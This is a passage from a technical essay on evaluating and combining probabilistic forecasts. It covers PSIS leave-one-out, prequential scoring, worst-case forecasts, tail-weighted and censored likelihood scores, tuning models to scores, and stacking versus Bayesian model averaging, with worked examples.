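Even ten refits can be slow, and leaving out one case at a time can take thousands. Statisticians usually fit a Bayesian model by simulation, which produces several thousand draws of its parameters, each a plausible set of values given the data. Importance sampling reuses the draws from one fit to all the data. To remove the influence of case i, it weights each draw θ by 1/p(yᵢ | θ), so draws under which the case is less likely count for more. The estimated probability of the left-out case is 1 divided by the average weight.

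In the rain example, θ is the chance of rain. When you leave out a rainy day, a draw of θ = 5% gets a weight of 20 and a draw of 50% gets a weight of 2. The average weight over the posterior is exactly 11/3. The estimated probability of rain on the left-out day is the reciprocal, 3/11, which is the same as you would get by refitting the model without that day.

However, a few huge weights can dominate the average. If it had rained on only one of the ten days, the weights for that day would have infinite variance, because the other nine days are compatible with a chance of rain close to zero. A finite set of draws usually misses the largest weights, so the average weight comes out too low and the estimated probability of the left-out case too high, which overstates the model's performance.

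Pareto smoothed importance sampling, or PSIS, reduces this problem and also shows when it is severe. For each case, it fits a standard curve for extreme values to the largest weights, about 190 of them with 4,000 draws, and replaces them with values from the curve. The curve's shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. In *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) follow the usual advice and refit the model for any case where k̂ is above 0.7.

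Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested this rule on 37 combinations of models and data, many of them chosen to be hard, with 100 runs of each. PSIS was accurate when every k̂ was at most 0.7. When any k̂ was higher, it was often far too optimistic. In one case it overstated the total logarithmic score by about 249 nats, while its estimated bias was only about 10 nats. Quadrupling the number of draws didn't generally fix the problem. In six combinations the estimated error was below 1 nat but the actual error was between 1.1 and 3.4 nats, and only the k̂ rule detected the failure.

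Researchers usually treat refitting for every case as the gold standard, but Vehtari and Bockting found that it can fail too, in the opposite direction. A refit estimates the probability of the left-out case by averaging over draws made without it. If the case is likely under only a few parameter values, the draws may miss those values, making the estimate too low. Refitting understated the total score by 78 nats for one model that was too narrow for its data. Combining the draws from the refits with those from the full fit gave a much more accurate estimate.

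One suggested approach is to start with PSIS and accept the result if every k̂ is at most 0.7 and the estimated error of the total is below 1 nat. Slower methods are used when either check fails, though sometimes it is better to change the model. On a data set about roaches, all the standard methods failed with a simple count model, but they all came within about 1 nat of the reference value with a more flexible one.

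### Scoring forward in time

Leaving out single cases is misleading for a time series because the model can use data from after the case it predicts. Suppose daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5°C and each day's departure from the average is 0.8 times the previous day's plus random noise. A forecaster who knows today's temperature can predict tomorrow's with a standard error of 3.0°C. Also knowing the temperature on the day after tomorrow would reduce the standard error to 2.3°C. Leave-one-out would measure this smaller error, even though the forecaster doesn't have the later temperature.

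You can estimate the expected score by scoring forecasts in the order in which someone could have made them. You fit the model to the first m cases, forecast case m + 1, score the forecast, add the case to the data and repeat. Philip Dawid named this approach "prequential" in 1984, from "predictive" and "sequential". His prequential principle holds that an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed, not on how they arrived at the forecasts or what they would have forecast if events had gone differently. The principle lets you compare a statistical model with a person who can't explain their method.

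Under the logarithmic score, a model's total is the logarithm of the probability it assigned in advance to the whole series, because adding the logarithms of successive forecast probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. For the ten days of weather, model A's total is −7.19 and model B's is −6.93, whatever the order of the wet and dry days. Bayesian model averaging bases its weights on these totals.

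Forward scoring includes forecasts that the model made with hardly any data. Model A's first forecast of 50%, for example, comes entirely from its starting assumption. Including these early forecasts is fair if you want to know how the model would have done from the beginning, but they are less relevant if you already have ten years of data and want to forecast next week, so analysts often leave them out.

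### What the leave-one-out average converges to

Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, prove that the leave-one-out score of a pool of the listed models with fixed weights approaches the pool's expected score as the number of cases grows. More precisely, the average squared difference between the two shrinks to zero. They prove this for the logarithmic score, squared error and absolute error, but not for the CRPS.

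The proof assumes that outcomes are independent, the list of models is finite, parameters and explanatory variables are bounded, and densities change smoothly. For squared error, each model must also have slightly more than four finite moments, which rules out very heavy tails. For absolute error, it must have slightly more than two. For the logarithmic score, the logarithm of each model's predictive density must stay within limits that depend only on the outcome, so no model can give zero density to a possible outcome.

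The expected score in the theorem is an average over a mixture of the listed models, not over an arbitrary true process. Le and Clarke claim the result only for M-complete problems. In their stricter version of the M-open view, nobody can conceive of a true process, so there is nothing for the average to converge to.

A forecaster who accepts that a true process exists has a simpler argument. If the outcomes are independent draws from a stable P_t, removing one case out of thousands usually barely changes the forecast, and the average of many scores approaches its expected value. This holds whether or not P_t is one of the candidates, but it doesn't establish how many cases are enough.

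### How much data it takes

To compare two forecasts, take the difference between their scores on each case and average the differences. This is much less noisy than comparing two separate averages when the same cases are hard for both forecasts. If the differences have standard deviation σ and the cases are independent, the average has a standard error of σ/√n. A true gap g is therefore two standard errors wide when

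n = 4(σ/g)²

With σ = 1 and g = 0.05, n is 1,600. Even then, the estimated gap reaches two standard errors only half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it.

| Cases | Standard error | Chance that the worse forecast looks better | Chance that the better one leads by two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 31% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 16% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 2% | 50% |
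| 6,400 | 0.0125 | below 0.01% | 98% |

If the true chance of rain is 60% every day, a forecaster who says 60% needs about 390 days to get two standard errors ahead of one who says 50% on the logarithmic score, and about 384 days on the Brier score.

These figures assume that you know the standard error. With cross-validation you must estimate it, and the usual formula treats the differences as independent even though each case helped to fit the forecasts for the others. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) simulated 2,000 data sets for each of several settings and compared leave-one-out estimates with the real difference in predictive performance. The estimated standard error was often too small when there was little data or when the two models made similar predictions.

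Leave-one-out behaves most strangely when the models are similar. Suppose the larger model adds a variable that has no effect. In some data sets the variable will look useful by chance, and leave-one-out will favour the larger model. But those are the data sets in which the spurious effect most damages new predictions, so the larger model's estimated advantage rises as its true advantage falls. Sivula and colleagues also show that the errors stay lopsided however much data you collect. In the simplest version of this problem, leave-one-out continues to choose the larger model about 16% of the time. This does little harm to prediction, since the two models predict almost equally well, but it makes leave-one-out a poor way to find out whether a small effect is real.

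In the simulations, a single outlier that neither model could explain biased the estimated difference, sometimes enough to change its sign. Cross-validation is the standard recommendation for M-open problems, where the models are also most likely to be badly wrong. Sivula and colleagues therefore advise checking and improving the models before comparing them.

*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) reports a related failure outside Bayesian statistics. Confidence intervals from cross-validation can be invalid for the difference between two methods even when they work for each method alone. The intervals were far too narrow in one example using the Lasso, a regression method that sets small effects to zero.

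Aki Vehtari's rules of thumb allow for some of this. As *Comparative biosignatures with systemic retrievals* (2025) reports them, a difference of less than 4 in the total logarithmic score is weak evidence, and a larger difference should also exceed two standard errors. The paper uses them to judge whether data favour a model with life over one without it.

For the CRPS, Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, prove error bounds that hold at any sample size, apart from a mild minimum for pools. They fit M models to one sample and use a separate sample of N independent cases to choose between them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected CRPS of the chosen model is at most

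4√(c ln(2M/δ)/N)

below that of the best model on the list. Here c depends on how widely the outcomes and forecasts spread, and √c is about as large as the outcome's standard deviation or larger. The bound grows only with the logarithm of M, so adding models to the list is cheap. Estimating the weights of a linear pool takes more data, and its bound is

8√(c(ln(2/δ) + M ln N)/N)

With ten models, 1,600 cases and δ = 5%, the first bound is 0.24√c and the second is 1.76√c. The second is at least about three times the average penalty of a perfect bell-shaped forecast, so it is no help at this sample size. Actual losses can be much smaller than these worst-case bounds. The bounds mainly show how the error shrinks with more cases. When choosing a model, four times as many cases halve the error.

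Both bounds assume that extreme outcomes are very rare. With heavier tails, learning can be much slower. For a four-parameter model fitted to outcomes with only four finite moments, Dombry and Zaoui's bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### Guarding against the worst case

Sometimes there are too few past cases to estimate anything, but you still know something about the process. You can then list every process that fits what you know and choose the forecast whose expected score is highest under the least favourable one:

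choose P to maximise the minimum of S(P, Q) over all Q in the set

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid developed the general theory of choosing the forecast with the highest worst-case expected score over a set of possible processes in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004). Under the logarithmic score, if any mixture of two processes in the set is also in the set, this forecast is the distribution in the set with the highest Shannon entropy.

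Suppose all you know about a loaded die is that its rolls average 4.5. The highest-entropy distribution with that mean gives each face 1.45 times the probability of the next lower face. If you use this distribution as the forecast, the logarithm of the probability rises by the same amount from each face to the next, so the expected logarithmic score depends only on the average roll. The forecast therefore has the same expected score, −1.61, for every die that averages 4.5. Any other forecast has a worst-case expected score below −1.61, because the logarithmic score is strictly proper and the highest-entropy distribution could be the true one.

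The same argument works for the Brier score, with the Brier score's entropy in place of Shannon entropy. Here the probabilities themselves must rise in equal steps.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case forecast, logarithmic score | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| Worst-case forecast, Brier score | 2.4% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 31.0% |

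With the worst-case method, unlike averaging over a belief, the answer depends on the score even when you may announce any distribution. The worst-case forecast under the logarithmic score gives a 1 more than twice the probability that it gets under the Brier score, because the logarithmic score penalises small probabilities much more heavily when the outcome occurs. If you know the mean and standard deviation of a continuous quantity, the worst-case forecast under the logarithmic score is the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

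The method's weakness is that its worst case is the least predictable process, which may not be the one you should worry about. Suppose the chance of a flood could be anywhere from 0.1% to 30%. The maximin forecast under the logarithmic score is 30%, because that is the value closest to 50%. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected score of this forecast is 0.35 nats lower than that of the best forecast.

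You can instead choose the forecast that minimises the largest divergence from any process in the set. A process then no longer counts as bad merely because its outcomes are hard to predict. The resulting forecast is about 11.7%, and its divergence is never more than 0.12 nats. Both answers depend heavily on the ends of the range. If you lower the upper end from 30% to 10%, the maximin forecast falls to 10% too, even if you always thought a chance above 10% very unlikely.

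## When proper scores agree on the best forecast and when they disagree

Even if you have enough data to know the expected score of every forecast in the decision space D, the choice of score can matter, because D may not contain the true process P_t.

### The nearest forecast

If P_t is in D, every strictly proper score selects it. If P_t isn't in D, each score selects the forecast in D with the smallest divergence from P_t. Different scores have different divergences, so they may select different forecasts.

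Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinitely many observed outcomes, and they see no alternative to choosing a score that suits the application.

If a forecaster must publish a single bell curve when the truth is the two-humped temperature distribution, the best curve has a standard deviation of about 6.2°C under the CRPS and 5.4°C under the logarithmic score. With heavy tails, the logarithmic score gives the wider curve. If the truth is a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the best bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 under the logarithmic score and about 0.72 under the CRPS. A bell curve's logarithmic score falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and the centre, while its CRPS falls roughly in proportion to the distance, so rare extremes widen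 the CRPS curve much less. According to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025), fitting by the CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood.

Neither curve forecasts extremes well. The true chance of an outcome more than 3 below the mean is 0.7%, but the logarithmic curve gives it 0.13% and the CRPS curve 0.002%.

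Proper scores can also agree on the best forecast when no available forecast matches the true probability. In the earlier example of a pool that can't go above 60% when the true chance of rain is 70%, the users who lose are those whose cost thresholds lie between the forecast and 70%. Raising the forecast to 60% removes users from that group and adds none, so no proper score gives any other forecast in the range a higher expected score. Scores disagree only when changing the forecast helps on some occasions, or for some users, and hurts on others.

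### Two models and one weight

Suppose a place has a dry season and a wet season of equal length. The true chance of rain is 2% on a dry-season day and 60% on a wet-season day. Model A forecasts 1% in the dry season and 30% in the wet season, and model B forecasts 20% and 60%. A is nearly right in the dry season, and B is exactly right in the wet season.

A linear pool with weight w on A forecasts 0.20 − 0.19w in the dry season and 0.60 − 0.30w in the wet season. More weight on A improves the first forecast and worsens the second. The expected Brier loss per day, compared with announcing the truth, is

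½[(0.18 − 0.19w)² + (0.30w)²]

The slope of this is zero when 0.19(0.18 − 0.19w) = 0.30 × 0.30w, which gives w = 0.0342/0.1261, or about 0.27.

For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected score with respect to a forecast p is (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), where q is the true chance. The condition for the best weight is therefore the same as for the Brier score, except that each season's error is divided by p(1 − p):

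0.19(p₁ − 0.02)/(p₁(1 − p₁)) = 0.30(0.60 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pool's dry-season and wet-season forecasts. The solution is w ≈ 0.48. At the Brier pool's forecasts, p(1 − p) is 0.126 in the dry season and 0.250 in the wet season, so the logarithmic score gives the dry-season error about twice as much weight, relative to the wet-season error, as the Brier score does.

| Weight on A | Dry-season forecast | Wet-season forecast | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
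|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B alone) | 20% | 60% | 0.0162 | 0.0764 |
| 0.27 | 14.8% | 51.9% | 0.0116 | 0.0555 |
| 0.48 | 10.9% | 45.6% | 0.0143 | 0.0504 |
| 1 (A alone) | 1% | 30% | 0.0451 | 0.0980 |
| 0.947 (dry), 0 (wet) | 2% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

Which pool suits someone better depends on the probability at which they take precautions. Someone using the Brier pool who takes precautions at 12% would take them throughout the dry season, although the true chance is only 2%. Someone using the logarithmic pool who takes precautions at 50% would wrongly go without them in the wet season.

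In the last row, each season has its own weight. In the dry season 0.20 − 0.19w = 0.02 gives w = 0.947, and in the wet season w = 0. The pool then matches the truth on every day, so it is the best pool under both scores. The scores would agree even if the true wet-season chance were 70%, which no pool can reach, because each season would be a separate yes/no problem with no trade-off between them. The extra weight helps only because the forecaster knows which season it is. If nothing observable in advance showed which days A is better on, the forecaster would have to use a single weight.

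You can check whether the ranking of two forecasters depends on the score by comparing their losses at each cost threshold. If one forecaster is at least as good at every threshold, all proper scores give the same ranking. Here, users with thresholds between 2% and 20% lose less with A, while those between 1% and 2% or between 30% and 60% lose less with B. The Brier and logarithmic scores both rank B above A, but a score with most of its weight between 2% and 20% would rank A first. Werner Ehm and colleagues proposed a plot of such comparisons, the Murphy diagram, in 2016.

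### Scores that concentrate on part of the range

A bank may care more about large losses than about ordinary days. It's tempting to take a proper score and multiply it by a weight that is large when the outcome is extreme. The result is improper. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1% and the forecaster's score counts ten times as much when a flood happens. The best announcement is then

(10 × 0.01)/(10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%

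whichever strictly proper score you started from. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, give the general rule. If the outcome comes from Q and the weight is w(y), the expected weighted score is highest for the distribution proportional to w(y)q(y), and not for Q.

If the weight is zero for ordinary outcomes, the best forecast gives them no probability. This happens when people judge forecasters only on days when disaster struck, because the forecaster who always predicts disaster looks best. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this the forecaster's dilemma. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) reports that two papers in 2011 pointed out the same mistake in a weighted logarithmic score proposed in 2007, which favoured forecasts that put too much probability in the region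 of interest.

One of those papers, by Cees Diks and colleagues, introduced the censored likelihood score as a replacement. For a region of interest A,

S(P, y) = log p(y) if y is in A

S(P, y) = log(1 − P(A)) if y is outside A

If the outcome falls inside the region, the forecaster gets the ordinary logarithmic score. If it falls outside, they get the logarithm of the total probability they gave to everything outside the region, however they spread it.

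Suppose you care about maximum temperatures above 24°C and compare two bell curves centred on 20°C. One has a standard deviation of 2°C and gives a 2.3% chance of exceeding 24°C, and the other has a standard deviation of 3°C and gives a 9.1% chance. If the maximum is 18°C, the narrow curve scores −0.02 and the wide one −0.10, and each curve would get the same score at 10°C as it does at 18°C. If the maximum is 25°C, the narrow curve scores −4.74 and the wide one −3.41.

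Holzmann and Klar's construction shows that the censored likelihood score is proper because it is the sum of two proper scores. When y is in A, log p(y) is the sum of log P(A) and log(p(y)/P(A)). The censored likelihood score is therefore a logarithmic score for whether the outcome lands in A, plus a logarithmic score for where in A it lands. Scoring only the second part would also be proper, but forecasters could then give the region far too little probability without lowering their score.

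You can also use other scores by censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then applying the original score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) does this for survival studies, where patients may still be alive when the study ends. It notes that the CRPS complicates this approach because it needs distances between outcomes, and "outside the region" has no position on the scale. For a region above a threshold t, the usual solution is to move every lower value up to t, in both the forecast and the outcome. Allen and colleagues show that this is the same as integrating the CRPS only over thresholds above t.

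Lerch and colleagues doubted that weighting a score towards a region of interest was worthwhile. If one of two forecasts is the truth, the most powerful test for telling them apart uses the ordinary logarithmic score, and their simulations showed no systematic gain from weighting when both forecasts were wrong. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting is meant to favour the forecast that is better in the region, even if it is worse elsewhere. In the simulations, all the forecasts were correct in the tail that the weighting ignored, so ignoring it could not help. Holzmann and Klar prove that the best test for this purpose compares censored likelihood scores. That seems right to me only for a user who doesn't care about the rest of the range.

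The censored likelihood score doesn't depend on how a forecast spreads probability outside the tail, so it isn't strictly proper, and fitting a model by it alone can leave several solutions tied for best. Wessel and colleagues therefore add it to an ordinary score, with a multiplier that sets the emphasis on the tail. Proper scores in general are limited in how well they can detect differences between tails. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2019 result by Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb that, under weak conditions, every distribution has others with different tail behaviour whose divergence from it is arbitrarily small.

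Wessel and colleagues show how emphasising a tail changes the best weights for pooling two forecasts. They drew 100,000 outcomes from bell curves with known centres and a standard deviation of 1. One forecast was calibrated overall but wrong in the tails, and the other was exactly right above the centre but too wide below it. Maximising the logarithmic score gave the first forecast a weight of 0.72. As they put more emphasis on the top 5% of outcomes, this weight fell towards zero.

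They then applied the idea to wind-speed forecasts for 124 British weather stations, treating speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. Three kinds of model fitted by the CRPS were unreliable for extreme winds, including two more flexible ones that used neural networks. For the simplest model, adding a tail-weighted CRPS reduced tail miscalibration by 45% but increased overall miscalibration by 14%. A direct penalty on tail miscalibration reduced it by 65% but nearly tripled overall miscalibration.

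### Tuning a model to a score

Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, tested whether it pays to fit a model with the score that will later judge it. Their forecasting model was an ARCH(1) model, a simple description of daily financial returns in which a large move today makes tomorrow's return more uncertain:

y_t = θ₁ + σ_t ε_t, with σ_t² = θ₂ + θ₃(y_{t−1} − θ₁)²

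Here y_t is the return on day t, θ₁ is the mean, and ε_t is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. They fitted the three parameters in six ways, by maximising the logarithmic score, the CRPS, or the censored likelihood score for the lowest 10%, lowest 20%, highest 20% or highest 10% of returns. For each way of fitting, they started with 1,000 simulated observations, forecast the next return, graded the forecast with all six scores, added the observed return to the data and refitted, repeating this until they had 5,000 forecasts.

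When the simulated returns came from an ARCH(1) model, the choice hardly mattered. Average logarithmic scores ranged only from −1.510 to −1.518, and the other five scores varied as little.

Next, they generated returns with Student t noise and a variance that also depended on the previous day's variance, which the forecasting model could not reproduce. The table shows four of the six versions with 3 degrees of freedom, the heaviest tails they tried.

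| Model tuned to | Logarithmic score | CRPS | Lowest 10% | Highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −2.335 | −1.248 | −0.568 | −0.574 |
| CRPS | −2.452 | −1.233 | −0.625 | −0.654 |
| Lowest 10% | −2.752 | −2.120 | −0.520 | −0.960 |
| Highest 10% | −2.736 | −2.093 | −0.957 | −0.513 |

Each version does best on the score it was tuned to. The version tuned to the lowest 10% scores only 0.048 higher there than the version tuned to the logarithmic score, and 0.417 lower on the logarithmic score. Its forecasts of large gains are even worse than the other version's, so it would suit someone who holds the asset and fears a crash, but not someone who has bet on a fall. Its advantage in the lower tail shrinks to 0.003 with 10 degrees of freedom and 0.001 with 30.

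The benefit of tuning to a tail disappeared when Martin and colleagues fixed the mean θ₁ at zero, its true value. The version tuned to the lowest 10% scored −0.565 on that tail, against −0.568 for the version tuned to the logarithmic score, and versions tuned to the upper tail did slightly better than either. The earlier gains had come from shifting the whole bell curve towards the tail of interest, which also explains the poor scores elsewhere. With the centre fixed, tuning to different tails produced almost the same forecasts. Only the CRPS version kept its advantage, at −1.233 against −1.248 on its own score.

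Real gains can take many forecasts to detect. With 3 degrees of freedom, a standard significance test needed about 20 forecasts to show that a model tuned to one tail beat a model tuned to the other. It needed more than 1,500 to show that a model tuned to a tail predicted that tail better than one tuned with the logarithmic score.

### Pools and stock indices

Tuning a pool to a particular score may gain less than tuning a single model, because a pool is more flexible than its members. Martin and colleagues pooled three simple models with bell-curve noise, none of which matched the simulated process, and chose both the models' parameters and the pool's weights by each of the six scores in turn. When the process had bell-curve or Student t noise, the pool tuned to the logarithmic score was best on all six scores, including the tail scores. This may be because maximising the logarithmic score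 is maximum likelihood estimation, which uses data most efficiently when a model is nearly right. Efficiency would matter especially here, since each set of weights came from only 50 forecasts.

When the noise was strongly skewed, a feature that none of the three models had, the pool tuned to the highest 10% scored better there than the logarithmic pool (−0.191 against −0.207). But the pool tuned to the CRPS scored worse than the logarithmic pool on the CRPS itself (−0.528 against −0.472).

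The same researchers forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 and on an index of emerging-market shares from March 2006 to May 2020, which includes the financial crisis and the first months of the pandemic. They used a constant bell curve, a GARCH model (an ARCH model whose variance also depends on the previous day's variance), a model with random volatility and sudden jumps, and a pool of all three. The table gives the average censored likelihood score for the lowest 10% of returns.

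| Forecast | S&P 500, tuned to log score | S&P 500, tuned to lowest 10% | Emerging markets, tuned to log score | Emerging markets, tuned to lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bell curve | −0.475 | −0.403 | −0.518 | −0.450 |
| GARCH | −0.359 | −0.337 | −0.400 | −0.383 |
| Volatility with jumps | −0.414 | −0.413 | −0.462 | −0.471 |
| Pool | −0.366 | −0.348 | −0.410 | −0.392 |

Tuning helped the crudest model most, but the GARCH model tuned to the logarithmic score still beat the constant bell curve tuned to the tail on both indices. Someone worried about crashes would therefore have gained more by switching to GARCH than by changing the score, and a little more by doing both. Tuning to the tail again made the forecasts much worse outside it. When the GARCH model was tuned to the lowest 10% of S&P 500 returns, its logarithmic score fell from −1.566 to −2.257.

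### Updating beliefs with a chosen score

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies each candidate forecast's prior weight by the exponential of its total logarithmic score. Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, replace this total with the total of whichever score matters to the user:

new weight of P ∝ prior weight of P × exp(k × total score of P on the data)

The constant k sets how quickly the data override the prior. With the logarithmic score and k = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. As in ordinary updating, processing the data in two batches gives the same result as processing them all at once.

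For other scores, k must be chosen carefully. Suppose it rains on exactly the expected 2 of 100 dry-season days and 60 of 100 wet-season days, and models A and B start with equal weights. The odds in favour of B become about 75 to 1 with the logarithmic score and about 320 to 1 with the Brier score and k = 1. With Brier's two-category version, which is twice as large, they become about 100,000 to 1, so doubling a score makes this method more confident even though the ranking stays the same. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues use k = 1 for the logarithmic and censored likelihood scores. For the CRPS, they choose k so that the weights change about as fast as under the logarithmic score.

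The choice of k matters much less with enough data. Under standard conditions, if k converges to a positive number, the weights provably concentrate on the candidate with the highest expected score. The resulting forecast also approaches the one you would get by maximising the score directly.

In simulations with skewed returns, an ARCH(1) model fitted by this method produced 2,000 forecasts. Focusing on the highest 10% of returns raised the score there from −0.275 under ordinary Bayesian updating to −0.240, but lowered the logarithmic score from −1.36 to −3.01. With a mixture of two better models, the upper-tail score rose by only 0.004 and the loss in logarithmic score was negligible.

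They also forecast 2,000 daily returns each for the US dollar index and the S&P 500. With the ARCH(1) model, focused updating beat ordinary updating on every score except the logarithmic one, where the two methods are identical. With a mixture of models, it no longer did better in the lower tail. They then checked value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on a stated share of days. For the S&P 500, losses passed the 10% level on 8.1% of days under ordinary updating and on 9.6% under updating focused on the lowest 10% of returns. The same lower-tail forecasts did very badly in the upper tail, where only 0.8% of days passed the level meant to mark the highest 10% of returns.

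The largest test used 23,000 yearly series from the 2018 M4 forecasting competition. The organisers' exponential smoothing model had come fourth overall for its prediction intervals, and Loaiza-Maya and colleagues refitted it using the competition's interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The refitted model beat the original on both the average and the median score. It also gave the best forecast for 5,823 series, more than any of the competition's top four methods. The competition winner still had a much better average, −23.9 against −34.0, because the smoothing model did very badly on a small share of the series, however it was fitted.

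## Choosing the weights of a mixture of forecasts

When a forecaster combines a fixed set of models in a linear pool, the only choice is how much weight to give each one. The two main methods for choosing the weights are stacking and Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which can produce very different results from the same data.

### Stacking

Stacking picks the weights that would have scored best on past cases. Each model forecasts every case without having seen it, by leave-one-out cross-validation or, for a time series, from earlier cases only. The weights then solve one problem:

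choose w to maximise (1/n) Σ S(w₁P₁,₋ᵢ + … + w_K P_K,₋ᵢ, yᵢ)

Here P_k,₋ᵢ is model k's forecast of case i, and S can be any proper score. With the logarithmic score, the objective becomes

(1/n) Σ log(w₁p₁,₋ᵢ(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K,₋ᵢ(yᵢ))

so all you need from each model is the density it gave to each outcome. You then fit the models to all the data and pool their forecasts with these weights. If the models had already seen the cases, the most flexible one would get too much weight, because it fits the noise best.

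David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 as a way to combine point predictions, and Leo Breiman developed it in 1996. In 2007, Stephen Hall and James Mitchell proposed choosing a linear pool's weights by maximising a proper score on past data, and they used the logarithmic score. John Geweke and Gianni Amisano worked out the theory of such pools in 2011, but only for time series, because leaving out one case at a time was too slow for other data. In 2018, Yao and colleagues made it fast enough with the importance-sampling shortcut, and they allowed any proper score.

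### Bayesian model averaging

BMA starts with a prior probability for each model and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave in advance to the whole data set:

weight of model k ∝ prior probability of k × p_k(y₁, …, y_n)

In the earlier example of ten days, three of them rainy, the model with an unknown constant chance of rain gave the observed sequence a probability of 1/1,320, and the model that always forecasts 50% gave it 1/1,024. If the two models start with equal weights, BMA gives them weights of 44% and 56% after the ten days.

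If you believe that one of the listed models is true, your own forecast is the linear pool with BMA's weights. Maximising your expected score over all linear pools therefore gives back those weights under the logarithmic score or any other strictly proper score, as long as no model's forecast is a mixture of the others. Yao adds that if you win 1 for naming the true model and 0 otherwise, your best choice is the model with the largest BMA weight.

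### Where the two methods part

Suppose that two models, A and B, gave these held-out densities to four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With weight w on A, the pool gives the first three outcomes a density of 0.1 + 0.3w and the last one 0.4 − 0.35w. Stacking maximises 3 log(0.1 + 0.3w) + log(0.4 − 0.35w). The slope is zero when

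0.9/(0.1 + 0.3w) = 0.35/(0.4 − 0.35w)

which gives w = 0.325/0.42, or 0.774.

Another method makes the weights proportional to the product of each model's held-out densities. The products are 0.0032 for A and 0.0004 for B, so the odds are 8 to 1 and A gets a weight of 0.889. If the models have no parameters to estimate, this method is exactly BMA with equal prior probabilities. Otherwise it is an approximation that Yao and colleagues call pseudo-BMA.

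If the same four outcomes occur ten times over, the best stacking weight stays at 0.774 because the stacking objective is an average. The odds from the products rise to 8¹⁰, about a billion to one, so A gets practically all the weight. Yao and colleagues also tried pseudo-BMA+, a softer version that recomputes the product weights many times, randomly reweighting the cases each time, and averages the results.

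| Rule | Weight on A, 4 cases | Average log score | Weight on A, 40 cases | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | −1.413 | 0.500 | −1.413 |
| Stacking | 0.774 | −1.338 | 0.774 | −1.338 |
| Product of densities | 0.889 | −1.358 | 1.000 | −1.436 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.754 | −1.339 | 0.978 | −1.413 |

With four cases, pseudo-BMA+ comes close to stacking. With 40 it has nearly reached A alone, so the random emphasis only delays the collapse.

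The collapse is reasonable if one model produced all the data, because more data make it easier to tell which one. If neither did, the extra data only confirm that A is better on average, and B still forecasts a quarter of the cases much better. Yao's rule of thumb is that when almost every case has one model clearly ahead, each model's stacking weight is roughly the share of cases it forecasts best. Here A is ahead on 75% of cases, close to its weight of 0.774. A model that is poor overall can therefore still deserve some weight. The model with the largest stacking weight isn't necessarily the best one to use alone, since it may fail badly on the remaining cases.

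In general, BMA's odds between two models grow like exp(n × gap), where the gap is the difference between their average logarithmic scores. With enough data, even a small gap leads BMA to put nearly all its weight on one model. In the two-season example, the model that was exactly right in the wet season led the other by 0.0216 nats a day. After a typical year, BMA would favour it by about 2,600 to 1, although the best pool's expected loss is about a third lower.

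BMA also depends heavily on priors that hardly affect the forecasts. Suppose you have 25 observations with a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.5. One model fixes the mean at 0, and the other estimates it, starting from a bell-shaped prior centred on 0. The table shows the effect of widening that prior.

| Standard deviation of the prior | BMA weight of the model that estimates the mean | Centre of its forecast |
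|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.481 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.500 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.500 |

The last three rows describe practically the same forecast. BMA weights a model by the probability it gave to the data in advance, and a prior ten times as wide puts about a tenth as much probability near the values that turn out to fit. People often choose very wide priors to express ignorance, without meaning to lower the model's weight. Stacking is much less sensitive to the prior's width, because each held-out forecast already draws on the other 24 observations.

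### Why kernel scores make the problem easy

For the Brier score, the CRPS and other kernel scores, finding the weights is a standard kind of optimisation problem. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, prove this for every kernel score. In the notation used earlier, L(x, x′) measures how different two outcomes are. Averages over a linear pool are weighted averages over its members, so the pool's average score is

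½ Σ Σ w_j w_l B_jl − Σ w_j c_j

B_jl is the average value of L between a draw from model j and an independent draw from model l, and c_j is the average value of L between a draw from model j and the actual outcome. Both are averages over the past cases.

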